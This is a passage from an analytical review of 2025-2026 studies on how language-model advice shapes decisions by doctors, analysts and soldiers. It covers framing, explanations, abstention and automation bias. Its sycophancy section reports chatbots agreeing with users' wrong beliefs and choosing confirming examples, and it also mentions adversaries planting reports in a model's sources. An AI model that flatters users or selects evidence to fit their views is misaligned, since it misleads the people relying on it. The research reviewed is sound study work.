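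Asking a model whether it is sure may not be a good way to check its answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), a study without human participants, found that models assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user, whether or not it was correct. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had supplied them and as high as 60 per cent when the model had.

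### The same facts in different words

People often choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 60 per cent chance of working than when they hear that it has a 40 per cent chance of not working, even though the two descriptions are equivalent. Psychologists call this a framing effect. When someone consults a language model, both the user's question and the model's answer can introduce framing.

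In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how a question's wording affects a model's advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, such as whether to adopt a treatment or make an investment. They presented each scenario with four probabilities of success, each in three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

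Changing the wording from gain to loss changed the recommendation in 32.4 per cent of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63 per cent of cases flipped between "yes" and "no". Loss wording made the advice more cautious in at least 92 per cent of the 2,153 changes, with 1,301 going from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain".

GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive to wording, at 63.3 per cent, and Qwen3-VL-235B the least, at 21.6 per cent. In a smaller test, the two wordings produced clearly more disagreement than repeated runs of one wording, so random sampling does not account for the effect. Putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the changes from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent in matched runs.

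Two staff officers who agree on the odds could therefore get different advice if one asks about the chance of holding a bridge and the other asks about the chance of losing it. Zhang and colleagues tested no decision makers, so it is unknown whether the officers would then decide differently. Three human raters found the answers to loss-worded questions more directive (3.55 versus 3.23 on a five-point scale) and the risks in them more prominent, but the tone no more certain.

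Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, studied the wording of answers. They use "rhetorical misalignment" to mean that a text leads its readers to worse decisions than a perfectly rational reader would make from the same information. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 points if it works and −10 if it fails, doing nothing is worth 0, and a text implies a 70 per cent chance of success. A rational reader treats the patient and gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If a vivid sentence about failure scares another reader into doing nothing, that reader gains 0, which is 4 points less because of the wording, even though every sentence in the text may be true.

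The experiment on people used 162 participants who reported medical training or clinical experience. They answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Overall accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but on average across eight models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81 per cent of cases.

Some of these harmful changes followed an analysis whose answer was correct. Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 5.6 per cent of the time when the model was right, compared with 10.3 per cent when it was wrong. In one example, the patient had earwax but heard well. The analysis mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, which led the participant to give up a correct answer.

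It is hard to know how much of this was due to wording, because all participants read an analysis before answering again, and we can't tell how many would have changed their minds after a second look alone. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 17.4 per cent of the time even after reading an analysis that reached the wrong answer, so the model's verdict was not the only influence on them. Participants also explained their changes after learning the correct answer, when it is easy to find something to blame.

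To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues gave the same information in different language to decision makers simulated by language models. They prompted one to reason rationally and others to show human biases. The simulated decision makers disagreed, which supports the idea that wording alone can matter. But the researchers had prompted for the biases, so the study doesn't measure how often real doctors have them.

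Keeping the information constant is also difficult. The paper's example contrasts "70% of patients improve" with "30% of patients experience adverse effects". These are different facts, because a patient can fail to improve without suffering adverse effects. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using exact complements.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants could ask for hints, which were written in eight styles, from direct answers to deliberately misleading hints. Accuracy improved most with direct answers and step-by-step explanations. People most liked hints that gave plausible but only loosely relevant context, so tuning an adviser to please its users could lead it to word its advice in a less helpful way. However, each style was tested on a different set of only five claims, so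 some of the apparent effect of style may come from the claims themselves. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory.

### An adviser that agrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite tests of seven model families in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average. They argue that such agreement can mislead a user who reasons perfectly well, even if the model says nothing false.

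Suppose a hidden rule produces sets of three numbers. A user has seen 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely. The first is "even numbers that go up by two", which allows 10 sets. The second is "any even numbers", which allows 100 sets, including those 10, and is the true rule. She tells the adviser that she favours the first rule, and it shows her 8-10-12, an example chosen to fit that rule.

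She treats each example as a random draw from the sets the true rule allows. The probability of drawing it would be 1/10 under her rule and 1/100 under the other, so she multiplies the odds on her rule by ten each time. She is about 91 per cent sure after one example and 99 per cent sure after two. But the adviser chose the examples to fit her rule, so they carry no information about which rule is true. If two sets had been drawn at random from those the true rule allows, there would have been a 99 per cent chance that at least one refuted her rule.

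Batista and Griffiths prove that if an adviser draws its examples from the user's hypothesis and the user treats them as independent evidence, the average belief across many users does not move towards the truth. Each user also becomes more confident in the hypothesis they started with.

They tested this on 557 people with a game much like the one above, in which the true rule was "all three numbers must be even". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their guess at the rule and how likely they thought it was to be right. The chatbot then gave them another set of three numbers. One group saw sets that fitted their guess, another saw sets that broke it, and a third saw sets from a list of random even numbers. A fourth group used the chatbot with its default behaviour, and a fifth used a version instructed to be enthusiastic and validating.

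Of those who saw random sets, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot's rate was about the same as the 8.4 per cent among people who saw sets chosen to fit their guess. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with the fitting sets. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw sets that contradicted their guess and by 56.8 among those who saw random ones. Most people in the random group never found the rule, so a large drop in confidence was appropriate for them.

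The results on confidence are firmer than those on discovery. Batista and Griffiths did not preregister the comparison between the default chatbot and random sets, although the difference of 23.6 points in discovery rates is far too large to be chance. One preregistered prediction was that sets fitting the guess would produce fewer discoveries than sets breaking it. The difference was in that direction (8.4 against 14.1 per cent) but was not statistically significant. About 16 per cent of the random group gave no final confidence rating, far too few to explain the gap of some 60 points in confidence.

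The harm came from the choice of examples, and praise doesn't seem to have added to it. Users of the enthusiastic chatbot found the rule 11.8 per cent of the time, if anything more often than users of the default one. Instructing a chatbot to stop complimenting people might therefore leave most of the harm in place.

Washington Technology cited this study as a warning about the Pentagon's use of chatbots, but the study's conditions were far from those of intelligence work. Participants spent about five minutes on an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake and no other source of information, whereas an intelligence analyst has several. Still, an analyst who asks a model for reports that bear on her theory also gives it the chance to return only those that support it. If the coordinator in the river town asks about the flood risk to the east bank, every gauge reading she gets may be accurate,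 but the answer may still leave out the calls about cracks in the ground.

### Explaining the verdict or the doubt

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of a language model's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty. The 208 participants were crowdworkers without special expertise. Each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group read reasons for the verdict. Another read reasons for the model's level of certainty, such as a conflict between two documents. A control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its answer on, and then had to choose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

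Warren and colleagues expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful and to reduce over-reliance, but the clearest result was that participants rated the documents the most useful source of information in every condition, whether the model was right or wrong. They consulted the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Participants who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

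The design encouraged people to pay attention to the AI. In early trials without a time limit, participants who had to judge whether the claims were true often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then set a five-minute limit per claim and changed the question to whether to use the model's verdict. People seem to do their own checking when they have time and the evidence is in front of them, which fits the earlier contrast between the cadets, who could look at the aircraft again, and the drone operators, who had only their memory to go on.

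Readers probably need the evidence placed very close to the summary. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering study in which people clicked on at least one linked source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Footnotes that readers don't open give them much less protection than the original paragraph shown beside the summary.

### When the adviser declines to answer

An adviser can also withhold advice when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. This should make the remaining advice better, but it may also change how people treat that advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision. The other group learned that the adviser would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of the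 first six decisions it displayed "No advice available."

Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. The roughly 30 per cent of participants who rated their own financial skills highest accepted the advice 38.2 per cent of the time if the adviser had always answered before, and 53.3 per cent if it had sometimes abstained. Everyone else accepted it 73.4 and 68.1 per cent of the time respectively, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people tire of weighing the adviser's view against their own, and that occasional abstentions spare them that effort.

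Another explanation is that the adviser that always answered annoyed people. Each scenario had two equally good options. Where the abstaining adviser stayed silent, the adviser that always answered recommended one of them even to people who had already picked the other. Some confident participants may have stopped listening. Acceptance is also a poor measure of benefit here, because on the last two decisions it includes people who switched between the two good options.

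The adviser's recommendations were always sound and its abstentions were random, so the experiment didn't test what happens when some advice is wrong. Suppose an adviser would be wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and confident users accept wrong advice as readily as they accepted right advice in the experiment. If it always answers, they accept 38.2 per cent of the 20 wrong recommendations, or about 7.6. If it declines to answer 20 questions, including 12 it would have got wrong, 8 wrong recommendations remain and users accept about 4.3. If it declines 20 at random, about 16 wrong recommendations remain and users accept about 8.5, which is more than if it had never abstained. Occasional abstention makes confident users more likely to accept the rest of the advice, so it is only safe for them if the adviser can recognise its own likely errors.

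### Prose against a bare label

It seems plausible that fluent prose makes people over-rely on advice more than a bare verdict would. To test this, an experimenter could give randomly assigned groups the same verdicts, some of them wrong, and add an explanation for only one group. Another group should get text of the same length that gives no real reasons, in case people respond to the mere presence of an explanation. If the claim is right, people who see the prose will give up more of their right answers when the advice is wrong, which would show up as a lower retention rate. Higher overall agreement would not confirm the claim, because people may be following more of the right advice.

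*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared the same kind of advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, without a measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. But the statistical test for a difference between the two effects was inconclusive, so the explanations may have made people more likely to accept correct advice in particular, or slightly more likely to accept any advice.

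In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), people used an AI adviser to look for cyber-intrusions into drones. When the adviser gave only its verdict, they agreed with it 74 per cent of the time and were right 62 per cent of the time. With explanations on a graphical dashboard, agreement rose to 86 per cent and accuracy to 74 per cent. With explanations in conversation, agreement was 89 per cent and accuracy 71 per cent. Over-reliance would produce this pattern of slightly more agreement and slightly less accuracy than with the dashboard, but differences of three points are weak evidence.

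*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against conversation. In the study, 306 people decided on loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's prediction and tools for exploring its reasons. People over-relied on the system with both a dashboard and a conversation, and more so when a language model powered the conversation. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. However, this compares prose with charts, and charts also give people much more information than a label.

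In two studies, participants did not report favouring a chatbot over a dashboard. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) found no reliable difference in how willing they were to make an industrial decision using information from only one or the other. In a companion study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants leaned towards the dashboard when asked which they would use with confidence, often because they could inspect its data. Both studies measured intentions, which may not match what the same people would do under pressure.

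The control with uninformative text has been run mainly on simulated readers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for human readers of energy forecasts. Prose explanations did not make these simulated readers more accurate on any of five tasks. In the control experiment, the presence of text raised their confidence, whatever the text contained. But in another of the experiments, adding prose to the same figures raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, which could be chance.

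In the closest study of human readers, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at spotting errors. The study measured what people believed about the model, not whether they gave up a correct answer of their own. In medicine, a radiology trial has also compared explanation formats. The experiments outside medicine support the claim that prose makes people agree with an adviser more often, but they don't establish whether the extra agreement is mainly with wrong advice.

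## Judgement: how accurate doctors and analysts are with advice

Doctors can follow a language model's advice more often without diagnosing more accurately. To find out whether advice improves judgement, researchers need three numbers from the same kind of cases: how often the person is right alone, how often the adviser is right alone, and how often the person is right with the advice. The advice helped if people are right more often with it than without it. If they are also right more often than the adviser alone, they contributed something it lacked.

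Many experiments leave one of these numbers out. The figure for unaided accuracy can also go out of date. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that endoscopists in one Polish study, after months of using AI, found fewer growths without it than they had before.

### How a rising average can hide new mistakes

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model adviser that searches guidelines and a textbook before answering. They also saw the passages CORA cited and judged whether each one supported its answer, after which they could change their own. They were right 70.8 per cent of the time alone and 82.6 per cent with CORA.

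The published counts are detailed enough to split the 736 decisions by whether CORA was right.

| | Decisions | Physician right before advice | Physician right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CORA right** | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| **CORA wrong** | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| **All** | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Overall accuracy rose by 12 points, but it fell by 18 points on the questions CORA got wrong. The overall figure doesn't show this drop because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. A patient whose case CORA gets wrong would be better off with a doctor who didn't consult it.

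If a is the adviser's accuracy, r is the physicians' accuracy when the adviser is right and w is their accuracy when it is wrong, then:

accuracy with advice = a × r + (1 − a) × w

CORA alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time. Physicians who saw its advice were right on 89.6 per cent of the questions it got right and 33.7 per cent of those it got wrong, so their overall accuracy was 82.6 per cent (0.875 × 0.896 + 0.125 × 0.337 = 0.826). They would have scored higher by accepting all its answers, because they got 67 questions wrong that CORA got right, and only 31 right that it got wrong.

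People with advice are more accurate than the adviser alone only if they correct more of its errors than they add. This gets harder as advisers improve, because there are fewer errors to correct. If an adviser is right in 99 of 100 cases, a doctor who wrongly overrules it twice will do worse than the adviser alone, even if they catch its one error.

These figures do not yet justify deferring to CORA. The researchers drew their questions from the 45 per cent of the question bank for which CORA's search had rated its material sufficient, and every question listed the right answer among its options. Neither condition is guaranteed when a doctor examines a patient's rash. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so part of the 12-point gain may come from answering a second time.

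The cited passages seem to have made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers. When CORA contradicted a physician's right answer, the physician stuck with the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have called a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

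### Seeing better or saying yes more often

Average accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two errors. It assumes that each case gives the observer some evidence, with more on average when the signal is present, and that the observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold.

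Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the observer can tell cases with a signal from cases without one. The decision threshold, written c, measures how much evidence the observer demands before saying yes. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate, which is the share of real signals that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of cases without a signal that get one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

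c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans with a tumour and 100 without, first alone and then with each of two advisers.

| | Tumours found | False alarms | Scans read correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
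| **Alone** | 69 | 31 | 138 of 200 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **With adviser A** | 84 | 50 | 134 of 200 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| **With adviser B** | 84 | 16 | 168 of 200 | 2.0 | 0 |

The doctor finds 15 more tumours with either adviser, but only adviser B makes her better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. She could have got the same result as with adviser A by reporting a tumour more readily. A researcher who tested her only on patients with tumours could not detect this difference between the advisers.

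Saying yes more often may still be the right policy. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the doctor minimises expected harm by acting whenever the probability of disease exceeds F / (F + M). When a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, she should act on any probability above 10 per cent.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women, AI support made breast screening better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading by two radiologists. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups, so d′ was about 3.0 with AI support and 2.8 without. However, the AI analysed images and gave no advice in prose, and the figures describe a whole screening programme rather than one reader's judgement.

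This calculation is seldom possible in trials of language models in diagnosis, because doctors usually have to name a disease and every patient has one.

### Experiments from before the current models

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Sánchez considers this experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

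When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the higher figures show their accuracy with correct advice, not without advice. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. Systems in clinical use are also wrong far less often than the suggestions in this study, which were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms.

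An eye-tracking experiment compared how ten British breast-screening readers performed with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. These missed cancers are errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not detect. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

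Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested how a language model affected the diagnostic reasoning of 50 American physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were fully qualified attending physicians and 24 were still in training, and each had an hour for up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in.

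The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent.

Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but they tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured the model somewhat, because it gave points for writing out evidence on both sides, and fatigue doesn't limit how much a model writes.

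Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Sánchez's conclusion that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis rests on the 2024 trial alone, so it now looks too pessimistic.

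The comparison between physicians with AI and the model alone has changed less. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the model alone in either of the later trials. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI also did no better than AI alone.

### Errors planted in a language model's advice

CORA's natural errors were too few for precise estimates. Researchers can get more errors by planting wrong advice, known as seeded errors, and testing whether people catch it. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a trial of this kind in Pakistan. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

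The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered the limits of language models and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations from the model scored 84.9 per cent, and those whose recommendations contained deliberately inserted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model.

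These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. If the physicians who ignored the model lost nothing, the loss among those who consulted it was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, but they reflect the effect of a single wrong recommendation better than the averages do.

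The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that training is useless. It also had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine actual harm from the altered recommendations with the loss of correct diagnoses that ChatGPT's original recommendations would have led to. Other evidence of harm comes from CORA, whose errors took physicians below their unaided accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes the same result in a simulated study of 223 health professionals who received incorrect AI advice.

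*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a remedy. The researchers gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

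The traffic light, which the researchers call a nudge, also gave physicians new information, because it averaged ratings from three other language models. Those models may have detected the planted errors fairly easily. They would probably do worse on mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, because they may make the same ones.

Doctors do catch many errors without such help. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses. Assessments that combined the model with a cardiologist contained fewer errors overall. But the 6.5 per cent includes only false statements that the cardiologists reported, so it may leave out any they missed.

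### What radiologists gain from the model's reasoning

Doctors might catch a model's errors more easily if it shows its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

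Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but other results in the same paper make me doubt this. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80 per cent of the cases right, against 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis and 65 per cent for the first item on the list. When the researchers kept only cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. This test doesn't settle the question, because it also removes the cases in which the format could have mattered most.

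When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis, so the reasoning didn't noticeably help them reject wrong advice. With a list of possible diagnoses, they gave the model's wrong first choice 80.0 per cent of the time, perhaps because a list looks as if somebody has already considered the alternatives.

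In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, too, seeing a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased answer. Physicians who got a biased answer often failed to improve or did worse. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 7 to almost 7,000.

The timing of advice may matter more than its format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred particularly strongly to a language model's explanation when they saw it before forming their own view.

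### A live adviser during the consultation

Doctors have to question a real patient to learn facts that a written case supplies at once. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and showed the doctor possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the assistant still produced diagnoses, but the doctor could not see them.

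Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, they included the right one 62.3 per cent of the time without the assistant and 74.6 per cent with it. The diagnosis they put first was right 47.8 per cent of the time without it and 57.0 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The scoring doesn't penalise wrong entries in the list of three, so a doctor who adds the assistant's suggestion will score better even if she can't tell whether it is right. Similarly, the doctor with adviser A found more tumours by saying yes more often. The doctors without the assistant also had no reference books or websites, which probably makes the assistant look better. The control group in the 2024 trial did have them. At least one author lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

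The hidden suggestions provided an unusually good baseline for over-reliance. When the assistant showed doctors a wrong diagnosis, they put it first in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 per cent). When it produced a wrong diagnosis but did not show it, doctors reached the same one on their own in 19 of 47 (40.4 per cent). Much of what looks like deference was therefore probably the doctors' own error. The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the true effect could be zero or very large. The same caution applies to the radiologists, some of whom would have made the model's mistake without seeing its advice.

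The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points. On the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by 7.7 points. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors in the same experiment often got wrong. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, the assisted doctors would look better on it even if the assistant had no effect. The reverse could happen on easy cases, so these results don't establish that doctors should leave the assistant off for them.

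### Specialists with real patients

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to PreA before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and the average consultation fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14 among patients who used PreA without staff help.

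To check whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients. The classifier did little better than chance. A comparison of five parts of the notes, from the history to the treatment plan, also found no significant difference. The researchers consider these results compelling evidence that specialists did not adopt the model's output directly.

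I find it much weaker than that. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's note in 66.7 per cent of the cases examined and disagreed in fewer than 6 per cent. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. When a chatbot and a specialist nearly always agree, the specialist will write the same note whether they copy the diagnosis or reach it independently. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 valued its preliminary diagnoses, which means many of them were probably paying attention to its advice.

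The trial's main outcomes were consultation time, coordination of care and ease of communication, rather than diagnostic accuracy. It is the most realistic of these experiments, but it provides the least information about judgement. Accuracy is harder to measure in a busy clinic than on written cases because there is often no known answer to check against.

### Soldiers analyse a gas attack

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested AI support on 29 German soldiers, most of them probably students on a master's course in intelligence. The soldiers had half an hour to brief a commander on the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Syria. They were given 50 press articles, of which about a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were unrelated.

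Fourteen soldiers used a tool called deepCOM, which answered questions in prose with references, summarised articles and highlighted names, places and dates. The other 15 used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search instead of these functions. All of them spent 25 minutes answering factual and analytical questions, then five minutes rating how likely statements were and how confident they were in their ratings. The researchers scored the soldiers against the answers of seven experienced analysts, who had worked without the AI functions or a time limit and took almost four hours on average.

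Soldiers with deepCOM scored 18.2 points on the questions, and those without it scored 11.5. With so few people, the difference could reasonably be anything from about 2 to 12 points. The soldiers with deepCOM also gave probabilities closer to the experts' (an average distance of 0.85, against 1.04 for the others), but their confidence was no closer. Both groups were less confident than the experts.

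The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town. On questions that needed an argument, the differences were not statistically significant, and Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. That is plausible, but time pressure could also explain the result, because some of these questions came near the end, when both groups were running out of time. They also suggest that the tool saves time, because the experts needed nearly four hours and the soldiers only half an hour. But both groups of soldiers had to stop after half an hour, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool saved time.

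The study doesn't report how deepCOM performed alone and included no planted errors, so it can't show what the soldiers did when the tool was wrong. It also doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the better search engine that came with it. The soldiers were scored against experts' judgements, which are a weaker ground truth than a confirmed diagnosis because a soldier lost points for disagreeing with the experts even when the experts were mistaken.

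### From the clinic to the command post

Wrong advice misleads experienced people too, especially when they can't easily check it, and this is the medical result most likely to carry over to military commanders. The effect does not seem to be limited to medicine or to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Commanders already take advice from staff officers, and there is no obvious reason why they would be immune to wrong advice.

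Doctors and commanders differ more in the feedback they get. A biopsy or a patient's recovery often shows a doctor whether the diagnosis was right, while a commander who evacuates a town or strikes a convoy may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Even medical feedback can fail to reveal that advice is poor. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model whose alerts clinicians saw one patient at a time. When researchers later tested it independently, it missed two-thirds of cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Commanders make fewer comparable decisions, so outside exercises they have little chance of learning how often the advice is wrong.

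The time available also varies more in war. Physicians in the written trials had 10 to 12 minutes per case, whereas a planning staff may have days and an air-defence crew may have seconds. Time pressure makes a fast summary more valuable, as it probably was for the soldiers with deepCOM, but it also removes the chance to check it.

The consequences of error also differ between settings, so a lower decision threshold that makes sense in cancer screening could be disastrous at sea. Advice that makes a radiologist more likely to report cancer sends some healthy women for another test, while advice that makes a ship's crew more likely to identify an aircraft as hostile can lead them to shoot down an airliner.

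Medical trials do not involve an adversary, but an enemy who knows which sources a military staff's language model uses can plant reports in them. The articles on Khan Shaykhun already covered a dispute between adversaries over what had happened. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike with sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran blamed a rebel chemical store.

A doctor can treat an adviser's past accuracy as a rough guide to the next patient, provided that the patient resembles the earlier ones, but a commander can't rely on it in this way because the enemy can influence which questions the adviser gets wrong. For example, an adviser might answer 95 of 100 questions correctly, but the enemy might have caused it to get the five questions about where the enemy will attack wrong.

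## Deliberation: whether people still reason before they decide

Accuracy scores don't show whether doctors and analysts reasoned their way to an answer or simply accepted the adviser's. A doctor who has compared the alternatives is more likely to notice when the adviser is wrong or lacks a fact.

### Offloading, surrender and justified deference

Cognitive offloading is handing a defined subtask to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) contrast it with cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Nave gives an example of offloading: using a calculator for the arithmetic in a problem while reasoning through the rest (quoted in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially*, 2026).

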